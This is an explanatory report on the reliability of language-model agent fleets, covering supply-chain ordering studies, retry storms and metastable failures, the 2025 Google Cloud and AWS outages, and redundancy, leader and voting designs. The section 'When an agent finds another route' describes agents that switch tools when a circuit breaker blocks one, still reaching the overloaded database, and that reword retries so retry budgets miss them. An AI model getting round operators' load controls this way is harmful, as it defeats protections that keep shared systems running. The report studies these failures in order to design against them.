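A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and neither made the runs noticeably more alike. They argue that the model had no stable ordering policy, so more samples reproduced the same poor reasoning. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that any difference remaining after the vote still grows at every stage.

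Two other measures worked better. One was a budget cap, which for Qwen over 25 weeks lowered the average cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. It also cut the standard deviation from 26% of the average to 12%. The cap limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, which a real firm can only estimate in advance. If the estimate is too high, the cap does little, and if it is too low, agents cannot respond to a real surge. A cap also stops extreme orders but doesn't improve ordinary ones.

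The researchers also trained the model further on simulated games, reinforcing decisions that led to lower costs. When one model was trained on all four positions, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the worst from 2,847 to 1,353. Training a separate model for each company on that company's costs made the chain perform worse than it did untrained. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs data on costs across the whole chain. But the best version of the joint training also scored each agent on its own costs, so the benefit may have come mainly from training one model on all four positions.

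### Batches, failed calls and reruns

A firm that already orders stock with a formula needs to know whether agents do better than the formula. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) compared three small models with two scripted rules in a chain of retailer, distributor, factory and supplier. One rule passed on each order unchanged. The other, a textbook rule, refilled stock to a target based on a smoothed forecast. Each game lasted 12 periods, with average demand of 12 units per period. In half the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods.

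The table shows the variance of orders divided by the variance of customer demand, averaged over three games:

| Orders decided by | Retailer | Supplier | Retailer, with fire | Supplier, with fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing orders on | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Textbook rule | 5.8 | 41 | 7.1 | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130 | 24.7 | 179 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52 | 8.0 | 110 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13 | 12.1 | 85 |

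All three models amplified demand, by 7 to 25 times at the retailer and by 13 to 179 times at the supplier. At every company, DeepSeek amplified it more than the textbook rule did, but the other two models sometimes amplified it less. In five of six comparisons, the whole chain scored lower with language models than with the scripted rules.

Much of the amplification came from batching, or placing large, infrequent orders. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, compared with 17% for the textbook rule. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The game had no charge per order that would have made batching worthwhile.

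The agents could post messages that all the others could read, and they mostly used them to share their orders, stock and forecasts. No company could spend more cash than it had or order more than 60 units at a time. Neither the messages nor the limits prevented the swings. The 60-unit limit was five times average demand, which left plenty of room for batches of 18 or 24, so a firm has to set its caps close to normal orders if it wants them to affect everyday behaviour.

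Failed calls to the models, rather than the agents' decisions, caused some of the swings in the first set of games. When a call failed, Amar's software recorded an order of zero. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions, mostly because its answer exceeded the length limit, and in eight of Luna's, because too many requests arrived at once. A firm's software could make the same mistake with real orders. It would be safer for the software to treat a missing answer as a fault and use a fixed rule for that order.

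Amar fixed most of these problems and ran the DeepSeek and Luna games again, which gave the figures in the table. Luna's games with the fire had no failed calls in either round, and demand was identical, so any difference between rounds had to come from randomness in the model. Between rounds, the factory's ratio in one game went from 7 to 113, and the supplier's ratio in another went from 8 to 134, a 17-fold difference. In the second round, the fire seemed to make the Luna factory's amplification about six times as large, but in the first round it made almost no difference.

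### One warning, four reactions

Giving every agent the same information can also create a new problem. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) placed a port between the factory and the importer in a version of the Beer Game with daily orders. On day 11, all four companies received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer could stock up before the possible closure only by ordering on day 11 or 12.

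A closure would cut off about 12 units, so a warning of a 50% chance of closure meant an expected shortage of six. The researchers first tested an ordering formula on 1,000 simulated demand patterns. The cheapest response they found was for the importer alone to raise its stock target by three units, which saved 6.3 on an average cost of about 650. When all four companies raised their targets by the full expected shortage, the cost rose by 62.8, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer, the only company about to lose its supply.

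The researchers then had language models make the decisions, one model per chain, on 10 of the demand patterns. In the table, the importer responds to the full expected shortage under both the formula and the rule estimated from human players. The extra orders are those the whole chain placed from day 11 to day 15 when the update raised the risk.

| Orders decided by | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered | Effect of warning on average cost |
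|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 593 | 14 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 13 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33 | +169 |
| Rule based on human players | 1,284 | 9 | −6 |

Three of the four models amplified the response. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up as well, although neither bought directly through the port. The warning raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all 10 demand patterns, while the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. No model gained on average even when the port did close.

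Sonnet lost the most without ordering the most, probably because it undercounted goods already on order, a mistake Sterman found in people. Terra, Sol and Opus gave goods on order 47% to 90% of the weight they gave to goods in stock, compared with 34% for Sterman's players. Sonnet gave them at most 27%, and at two of the four companies it ordered more when more was already on its way. It also kept placing extra orders while the port was closed. Four models are too few to prove that undercounting caused the loss. A firm can check its own agents for this bias by testing whether they order less when more goods are in transit. It could also have ordinary software subtract pending orders, so that the model only has to supply a forecast.

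### Comparing the studies

The normal-weather costs in the typhoon study help explain why Long and colleagues report large savings while Amar finds agents worse than scripted rules. In normal weather, all four models ran up lower costs than the rule based on human players but higher costs than the formula. Agents can therefore clearly outperform inexperienced people and still raise costs for a firm that already uses a well-tuned formula.

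Agents' results can also vary between runs and still be good on average. Qwen's highest cost in 30 runs of the 25-week game was 2,847, and four of the six student teams that the researchers kept for that length had higher costs. The agents were less reliable than a formula, which places the same orders whenever it gets the same data, but they varied less than the student teams.

The studies' results differ more sharply on the bullwhip effect. In normal weather, all four models in the typhoon study ordered more steadily than customers bought, with average ratios below 1 at every company. But the studies used different models and different patterns of demand. An agent that orders twice the average every other period, and nothing in between, would have a ratio of 2.4 in the typhoon study, where daily demand varied between 0 and 8. In Amar's game, where demand stayed within about three units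 of 12, the same ordering pattern would give a ratio of at least 16. The typhoon agents also knew the full range of demand and saw their pending orders in every prompt. Ratios from different games are therefore a poor way to rank models.

The number of runs limits what each study can establish. Thirty runs measure an average fairly well, with a standard error of about 8% of the average cost for GPT-5 mini, but they are much less reliable for detecting rare failures. If one run in 20 ends in disaster, there is an 86% chance that three runs will include no disasters, and a 21% chance that 30 runs will include none. Three games per setting are enough to support Amar's broad finding that models amplify demand, but too few to show how one model responds to a fire. The broad finding held in both rounds for the two models that played twice.

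Before letting agents place orders, a firm could simulate their decisions using its own lead times, prices and past demand. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 100 goes badly, it would need about 300 runs without a bad one. The result would apply only to the conditions simulated. Amar's whole pilot cost less than $1 in model fees, so 300 runs should be affordable with small models.

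## How overload can outlast the event that caused it

Agents that order exactly the right amount can still overload the systems they share, because every reading, decision and order uses a database, a network and usually a language-model server. Suppose 600 agents each query the same database once a minute, and the database can answer 100 queries a second. It receives 10 queries a second if the agents space their queries evenly, but if they all query on the minute, it receives 600 at once and the last agent waits six seconds.

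Engineers call it a *thundering herd* when many programs wake or retry at the same moment and overwhelm something they all depend on. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes customers whose servers all sent requests in the first few seconds of a minute, or just after midnight. Once those customers spread their requests out, the same work needed less server capacity.

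A single herd soon passes. It does more damage if the agents that are still waiting send their requests again.

### How retries multiply

Most software retries a request that fails or takes too long, which works well for brief, random faults. But retries can multiply when several layers of software each make them. Suppose a request passes through five layers, the lowest of which queries a database, and each layer makes up to three attempts. If the database doesn't respond, the lowest layer tries three times and reports a failure. The layer above then calls the lowest layer twice more, bringing the total to nine queries. With all five layers, one request becomes 3⁵ = 243 queries.

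The load grows this much only when nearly everything fails. If half of all queries fail at random, the same five layers send about two queries per request, because most requests succeed before the upper layers have to retry. At a 90% failure rate they send about ten. A test with a few random errors will therefore understate the load that retries can add. *RetryGuard* (2025) found a similar jump in a model of cloud services, where the retry rate rose steeply as soon as new requests exceeded capacity.

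An agent adds another layer of retries. If a tool's software already tries a failing database query three times and the agent calls the tool three times, the database receives nine queries. Amazon usually retries at only one layer, but if that is the top layer, each retry repeats work that the lower layers had already finished.

### Metastable failure

In a *metastable failure*, a temporary event overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the event has ended. Bronson and colleagues set out the idea in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

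Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second in order of arrival, and 80 new ones arrive each second. Callers give up after 10 seconds and try again, making up to three attempts. The server cannot detect that a caller has given up, so it processes abandoned requests too.

1. **The trigger:** The server stalls for 30 seconds. In that time 2,400 new requests arrive, and second and third attempts bring the queue to 4,800.
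2. **The feedback loop:** The server returns to full speed, but a request that joins the queue now waits 48 seconds, so its caller gives up before the answer is ready. Every caller makes all three attempts, which turns 80 new requests a second into 240.
3. **The lasting overload:** The server completes 100 requests a second, so the queue grows by 140 a second. The stall is over and demand is normal, but no caller gets an answer.

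Without retries, the queue would have started at 2,400 and shrunk by 20 a second, and callers would have started getting answers in time again after 70 seconds. Because callers do retry, even emptying the queue may not end the overload. At any moment, about 1,600 callers have an attempt left. If a restart breaks their connections and they all try again immediately, they form a 16-second queue, which is again longer than callers will wait.

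In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) calculate the load below which a system always recovers by dividing its capacity by the largest factor by which its reaction can multiply the load. In the example here, this threshold is 100/3, or about 33 new requests a second. Allowing only one retry would raise it to 50. Above the threshold, a system is vulnerable but doesn't always fail. A five-second stall would do no lasting harm in the example, because no request would wait long enough to be retried.

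Firms often run vulnerable systems because spare capacity is expensive. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the overload can continue even if nobody retries.

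Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, some with less certainty than others. Retries sustained more than half of them, and the outages most often lasted four to ten hours. Metastable failures also accounted for at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade. The other figures come from incidents serious enough for a public report, so they don't show how common these failures are in everyday operations.

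In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to components whose attempts to recover disturb one another. This closely resembles an amplified response, since every caller in the example had a good reason to try again. They also argue that overload is only one form of metastable failure. At a large gaming platform, for example, the same kind of interaction made the number of active servers oscillate.

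### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. The outage began in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. In May, Google had added a feature to it that could not handle blank fields. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields spread to every region within seconds and made Service Control crash repeatedly.

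Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty feature everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, including us-central-1, copies of Service Control overloaded the database table they all read as they restarted, which Google calls a "herd effect". According to Google's report, the program lacked "randomized exponential backoff", which would have spread the load over time. Engineers limited how fast new copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central-1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

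The overload outlasted the original fault. Google's report doesn't show whether it would have sustained itself without the engineers' intervention, so the case may not be a full metastable failure. The congestive collapse during the AWS outage of October 2025 may be a stronger example. A firm restarting a fleet of agents faces the same risk as Google, since every agent may begin by reading the same shared state. Starting the agents in small batches would keep them from all reading it at once.

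### What each protection prevents and costs

| Protection | How it works | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential backoff | The caller waits longer after each failure, such as 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds | Rapid, repeated attempts | Slower recovery from brief faults |
| Jitter | Software adds a random amount to each wait | Callers that failed together retrying together | Longer waits for some callers, and faults that are harder to trace |
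| Retry budget | Software caps retries, for example at 10% of new requests | Retries multiplying the load | Failed requests that another attempt might have saved |
| Circuit breaker | The caller stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold | Pointless calls to a failed service | Blocked calls that would have worked |
| Load shedding | The server refuses requests it cannot handle in time | Queues longer than callers will wait | Lost or postponed work |

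Backoff delays retries but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. In the example, if every caller still makes three attempts, the server eventually receives 240 attempts a second again. Backoff prevents this only if it spreads the retries thinly enough to fit within the server's spare capacity of 20 requests a second. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that exponential backoff removed the failure in their simulation, where 30 requests arrived per step and the server could handle 35. But in their model a late answer still counted and ended the retries, whereas in the example it is lost.

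They prefer a different remedy, in which the server handles first attempts before retries. The server in the example would then immediately answer all 80 new requests that arrive each second and use its remaining capacity for retries. New callers would avoid the delay that backoff causes, but the server would need a way to recognise retries.

Agents that fail together and follow the same backoff rule also retry together, unless jitter, a random variation in the delay, spreads their retries out. Ordinary software should generate the random number, since language models are poor at randomness. For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine a fixed offset instead of a new random one for each run, so that any overload follows a pattern engineers can recognise.

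A retry budget limits total retries most directly. With a 10% budget, the server in the example would receive at most 88 attempts a second and would start answering in time again about 130 seconds after the stall. A budget set as a share of each agent's own requests works for a fleet of any size, because total retries stay within 10% of requests, whereas a fixed number of retries a minute for each agent lets the total grow with the fleet. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's programming tools combine backoff, jitter and a retry quota by default, so agents that use them to reach AWS already have some protection.

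Circuit breakers are more controversial. The Amazon Builders' Library article warns that they are hard to test, because the system suddenly behaves differently when one trips, and that they can add significantly to recovery time. It favours a local limit on retries, which allows them freely until an allowance runs out and then only at a fixed rate.

Engineers used load shedding in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, but judging how much to shed is hard. In the example, if callers keep making three attempts each, cutting new requests from 80 to 50 a second still leaves 150 attempts a second, so the queue keeps growing.

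#### A test on language-model servers

Another apparent remedy is to cancel work when its caller gives up. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested this on a server running three open language models in turn. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, jumped to 270% for 107 seconds, and returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Callers gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times.

Without retries, service recovered within those 12 minutes for all three models. With retries and no cancellation, the server delivered none of the calls that arrived after the surge. With cancellation, it delivered between 12% and 38% of them, but service did not recover in any run. Detailed records for one model suggest why. The retries that the server processed had typically waited so long that it began work on them less than half a second before they timed out. Between 79% and 85% of its work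 on reading prompts went to calls that it later cancelled.

A retry budget restored service, but many calls from the surge itself went unanswered. *Coalescing* connects a retry to the work already under way for the same call, so the retry adds no load. With coalescing on and cancellation off, every call from the surge onwards got an answer, though some were late. Coalescing failed when cancellation was immediate, because the work was removed before the retry could connect to it. A ten-second grace period before cancellation fixed this in tests on one model.

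The traffic was synthetic, and the two-minute limit covered the whole call. OpenAI's standard software waits up to ten minutes for each new piece of an answer, so it would time out less often. The results are most relevant to agents with a strict time limit for each step.

### When an agent finds another route

These protections work best when a failed call is either dropped or retried in a recognisable form. But a language-model agent can also try a different tool. Suppose the stock database is overloaded and a circuit breaker stops calls to the stock-lookup tool. An agent may then try the reporting tool, which reads the same database but has its own breaker, so calls can still reach the overloaded database. If the reporting tool read a different database, the fleet might overload that one instead.

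*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tested agents with unreliable tools, found that some models mostly retry while others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, mostly switch. Switching makes sense when a fault will last until someone repairs the tool, but it is less helpful during a brief overload. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified faults from public reports about agents' tools and found that about 91% were lasting, though they note that such reports over-represent lasting faults.

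Agents also change their requests when they call the same tool again. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22% of trials, but rarely with an identical request. Software that recognises retries by their exact wording would count most of these calls as new requests, so neither coalescing nor a retry budget would catch them.

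In the older *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents often failed to find a backup plan. These experiments measured how well agents coped with faulty tools, not how much load a fleet adds to whatever alternative it switches to.

In a test of ordinary software for *ContinuityBench* (2026), a model provider failed and 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup that accepted 15 a minute. The backup refused most of them, and the refused requests were all retried exactly two seconds later, which kept the backup unavailable. Longer, randomised waits between retries (backoff with jitter) would have broken the cycle, but the backup would still have needed almost seven minutes to serve all 100 requests.

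Something similar happened on a much larger scale on 20 October 2026, when a power failure shut down one of the three zones in a UK region of Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud (2026), redirected queries, databases and computing jobs used up the available capacity in the other zones and caused errors across the region. After the power returned, engineers gradually let traffic back into the zone.

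A firm could tell its agents in the prompt when to retry, but such instructions may be unreliable. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid label for safely repeating an action and an unsuitable one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid label in 39 of 40 decisions when the unsuitable one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time.

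A limit on attempts is safer if ordinary software enforces it and counts attempts by task instead of by tool. If incident 41 is allowed five attempts, an agent that switches from the stock tool to the reporting tool still has only five in total. The software has to add the incident number to every tool call, because an agent that rewords its requests may also leave the number out.

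## What redundancy protects against and what it adds

If an agent crashes or runs out of attempts, its incident goes unhandled. Firms usually protect against this through redundancy, giving several agents the same job so that one can respond if another fails.

If each of N agents fails to respond with probability q, and the failures are independent, the probability that none of them responds is q^N. An agent with q = 0.05 misses one incident in 20. Three such agents all miss the same incident with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 incidents.

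But one fault, such as an expired password that every agent uses, can disable or mislead all the redundant agents at once. This is called a *common-cause failure*. If a tenth of each agent's failures are of this kind, shared faults make all three agents miss an incident with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and separate failures add about 0.0001. The three agents then miss about one incident in 200, roughly 40 times as many as if their failures were independent.

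| Agents | Nobody responds, independent failures | A tenth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 2.5% |
| 10 | practically never | 0.50% | 2.5% |

Engineers call this the *beta-factor model*, after β, the share of failures that have a common cause. Adding agents can't reduce the chance that no agent responds below βq. K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model assumes that a shared fault always disables every component, so it ignores faults that disable two out of three. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a more detailed model for reactors but considers the simple one useful when data on shared failures is limited, as it is for AI agents.

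A checklist in IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for control units and 1% to 10% for sensors. Copies of one language model probably have a much higher β. When failures are rare, β is roughly equal to the correlation between two agents' failures, and Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same family. At that level, three agents would all fail together about half as often as a single agent would fail. But Chen's figure comes from wrong answers to test questions, so it is only a rough guide to missed incidents.

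The money for a spare agent could instead buy more reasoning time for the first one. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare the two options in a simplified mathematical model. With enough agents, redundancy is more reliable if the failure rate from shared faults is lower than one agent's failure rate with unlimited reasoning time. For example, if an agent fails 5% of the time and half of those failures come from shared faults, spares cannot bring the rate below 2.5%. If longer reasoning would bring it down to 2%, that would be the better use of the money, although longer reasoning does not help when an agent crashes.

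A firm can also lower β. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the *coupling factor*, the common property that exposes several components to it, such as the same software, procedures, staff or location. Separating components seems to weaken the coupling. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at nuclear plants, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Components with different designs can still share a link that is easy to miss. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, for example, seals failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps. Agents that run on different models but read the same dashboard have a similar weakness, so an ordinary script with its own data source may be a better backup than a third language model.

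Redundancy also adds duplicate responses and false alarms, because every working spare may act. If three agents each respond independently to 95% of incidents, at least two respond to the same incident 99% of the time. If each response is an order for 100 units, the firm orders an average of 285 units per incident. If each agent also wrongly responds to 5% of harmless signals, again independently, at least one of the three responds to 14% of them.

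Making actions idempotent prevents most of the harm from duplicates. Amazon had taken that precaution in the system that caused the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, but redundancy still created a fault that none of the redundant copies could repair.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB by name, and DNS, the internet's address book, translates that name into the addresses of load balancers, which distribute the traffic. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two programs managed those addresses. The DNS Planner regularly produced a new plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of the DNS Enactor ran independently in separate groups of data centres and all applied the same plans, so the addresses would stay up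 to date even if two copies failed.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later explained the details in a talk, which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published as an automatic transcript. An Enactor had to obtain a lock before it could change a DNS name's addresses, and if another Enactor held the lock, it waited and tried again. Applying the same plan twice did no harm. On 19 October, the following happened (all times are Pacific):

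1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and started to apply it.
2. A failed several times in a row to obtain a lock. While it waited, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applied one of the newest plans to every name, then started a clean-up to delete very old plans.
4. A obtained the lock for DynamoDB's main name and replaced B's plan with its own. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
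5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was many versions old. That plan was now in use, so at 11:48 pm DynamoDB's main name stopped leading to any address.

The lock had worked, because A and B never changed the same name at the same time. A fencing token tied to the lock would probably not have stopped A either, since A had obtained its lock most recently and would have had the highest number. To stop A, the software would have had to compare the two plans' version numbers when A wrote its changes.

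The three Enactors then failed together. Each update had to record which plan it was replacing, so that engineers could return to it. That plan no longer existed and the code could not handle its absence, so no Enactor could install a new one. Many of the engineers' repair tools also needed a working Enactor. According to Kazuya's transcript, hundreds of alarms went off, and the one pointing directly to the cause got lost among them. Engineers had identified the problem by 12:38 am and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

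In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely asked why one Enactor had become so slow. Howard answered that it kept losing the contest for the lock, but he didn't explain why it lost so many times in a row. After the outage, his team modelled the original design mathematically and found that it was correct, but that the code had diverged from it over the years.

#### From the database to the servers

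EC2, the service that rents out servers, had problems for much longer. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Customers' existing machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

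When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 am, the program tried to obtain new leases across the whole region. It needed so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It looks like a metastable failure, sustained by the program's own retries. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease.

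New machines could start again, but the backlog delayed their network settings. The system that checks the health of AWS's Network Load Balancers tested new machines before their settings had arrived, so healthy components failed one check and passed the next. The system kept removing them from service and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered automatic switching away from whole zones and took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers disabled the automatic switching, and the healthy capacity returned to service. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 pm.

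AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. It also announced three changes to the other systems:

- A "velocity control" will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a switch between zones.
- New tests will cover the recovery of leases at large scale.
- The system that distributes network settings will limit incoming work according to the length of its queue.

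The velocity control matters most for redundancy. Suppose it lets a load balancer remove at most two of its ten components. If a faulty check reports all ten as unhealthy, eight stay in service. But if five components really have failed, three failed components also stay in service. The limit makes sense because a fault in the check is more likely than the simultaneous failure of most components.

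Redundancy had still served AWS well most of the time. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the previous year and 99.95% over five years. Those figures amount to about 14 and 22 hours of downtime. The outage lasted 14 and a half hours, so it accounts for nearly all of the first figure and about two-thirds of the second. The beta-factor model also predicts that once spares cover the separate failures, the rare shared ones make up most of what remains.

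#### What the outage shows about AI agents

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* compares the case with AI agents and raises the question of what happens when automated decisions amplify a problem. The comparison is structurally reasonable. The Enactors had no orchestrator, and each followed a sensible rule while acting independently on a shared record. A fleet of language-model agents with the same structure could fail in the same way, and would be more exposed to stale checks because of the long gap between when an agent reads and when it acts.

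But the Enactors were conventional programs, so the outage is not evidence of how often language models misjudge a situation or make the same mistake together. We also can't tell from it whether language-model agents would have done better. One might have stopped after detecting that the clean-up was about to delete the plan in use, or it might equally have responded to the failed updates by trying something more drastic.

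### Acting or waiting when a connection breaks

Spare agents often run at separate sites so that a power cut or fire at one site doesn't stop them all. But the connection between the sites can fail while the agents keep working. Suppose agents in London and Leeds each have a copy of the refund record. The connection fails, and the London agent refunds a customer, who then asks the Leeds agent for the same refund. The Leeds agent can rely on its own copy, which doesn't show the first refund, and pay again, or it can keep the customer waiting until the connection returns.

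No software can avoid this choice, because the Leeds agent has the same information whether or not London has paid. This is the core of the *CAP theorem*, which Eric Brewer conjectured and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions: *consistency* means that every read returns the latest write or an error, *availability* means that every request gets a non-error answer, and a *partition* is a break in the network. During a partition, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability. Google's *Managing Critical State* points out that partitions are inevitable, so firms have to decide in advance which of the two to give up.

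The better choice depends on the action. Let p be the probability that another agent has already acted, D the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of leaving the job undone until the connection returns. Acting has the lower expected cost if pD < (1−p)M, or

p < M/(M + D).

If a duplicate refund costs £100 and a delay costs £5 in goodwill, the agent should pay only if p, the probability that another agent has already paid, is below about 5%. If a missing server would cost £5,000 in lost sales and a surplus one costs £50, the agent should start a server unless it is 99% sure that another agent has done so. Agents that have lost contact with one another may all decide to act, so D has to include all the duplicates that could result.

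A third option is to stop making changes and keep the service running on its last known settings. Howard recommends building systems that can "freeze" in this way. DynamoDB did so after the outage, when engineers had turned off automatic management of its addresses everywhere. The first region got the corrected software on 24 October and the last on 28 October, so the database ran on frozen addresses for four to eight days. This worked because Amazon adds capacity to DynamoDB weeks or months before it is needed. A fleet that adjusts capacity every few minutes could not stay frozen for nearly as long.

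Agents face a similar choice even when the network is fine. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a tension between ensuring that all agents share the same understanding of a fact and answering before they have all finished reasoning. This is only an analogy to the theorem, but the practical problem is similar because an agent that is still reasoning looks the same from outside as one that has crashed.

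### All-active agents, leaders and votes

A firm can let all its redundant agents act, let one leader act while the others stand by, or have the agents vote. The table compares these designs for three agents whose errors are independent. Each agent misses 5% of real incidents and wrongly responds to 5% of harmless signals.

| Design | Missed responses | Duplicate responses | Responses to harmless signals | Speed |
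|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active | 0.01% | 99% of incidents | 14% | That of the fastest agent |
| Leader with two standbys | 0.01% if standbys detect every failure, 5% if they detect none | Rare, mostly at a handover | About 5% | That of the leader, but slower after a crash |
| Majority vote | 0.7% | None, if one program acts on the result | 0.7% | That of the second agent to agree, plus the count |

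Shared failures narrow the gap between the voting and all-active designs. If agents fail independently, a vote misses 58 times as many incidents as three all-active agents. If a tenth of failures are shared, it misses only about twice as many (1.1% compared with 0.5%).

Letting all agents act is the best choice when a missed response does serious harm and repeats are harmless, as with raising an alarm. DynamoDB itself does this when it looks up where a piece of data is stored. It sends the same request to two servers and uses whichever answer arrives first, so one slow or failed server causes no delay. This doubles the load on those servers, but Howard considers that a small drawback because they are a tiny part of the whole system.

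#### One leader at a time

Having a leader suits actions whose effects add up, such as ordering stock, because only one agent normally places orders. It also costs less, since the standbys do not need to run a model until they take over. The main drawback is the delay in replacing a leader that crashes. In the design Google Cloud describes, the leader holds a lease, and the others choose a new leader only when the lease expires. With a one-minute lease, a crash can leave the job undone for up to a minute, plus the time the new leader needs to reason.

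Choosing the leader reliably is difficult. Google describes pairs of file servers that monitored each other with regular messages. If one server stopped receiving them, it sent the other a shutdown command and took over. When the network was slow, both servers could send the command. Both then acted as leader and could corrupt the data if the commands were lost, or both shut down if the commands arrived.

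A majority vote among the machines solves this. With five machines, a leader needs three votes, and since any two groups of three share at least one machine, two leaders cannot both win the same election. If the network splits the machines three and two, only the group of three can elect a leader and the group of two must wait, which puts consistency ahead of availability. Two machines are too few, because neither has a majority once it loses contact with the other. Google recommends formally proven, thoroughly tested software for such elections and names ZooKeeper, Consul and etcd as services that provide it.

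Even a proven method of leader election is not enough on its own. In *Leader Election*, Medworth (2025) cites a serious outage at a Google service whose engineers thought they were doing everything right, and recommends fencing.

Ordinary software, not the model, usually renews a language-model agent's lease. Renewals can therefore continue while the model misreads the dashboard or repeats the same failed step, and the standbys then never take over. Standbys should instead monitor whether the work gets done, for instance by taking over any incident still open after ten minutes.

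#### Voting on the answer

Voting is the best of these designs for actions such as deleting customer data, where a mistake is worse than a delay. Its value depends on which agents vote. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read web pages about nine chemicals and list the official hazard codes. Each model read each page ten times, except for three calls that failed for technical reasons.

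| Decided by | Wrong lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority of the three | 1 of 90 |

The vote protected against the weakest model but did not beat the best one. A vote is useful when a firm does not know which model is best for a task, but a firm that does know may do as well with that model alone. The test covered only nine chemicals, and all of Gemini's errors were on one of them, so the data are too limited to show whether the vote and the best model perform differently.

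The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding voters doesn't protect against that. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. They also tested the effect of failures with a common cause and found it small, but their calculation probably understates it. It caps the rate of shared failures at the strongest model's failure rate, so it leaves out blind spots that only the two weaker models share, which would lead them to outvote the strongest.

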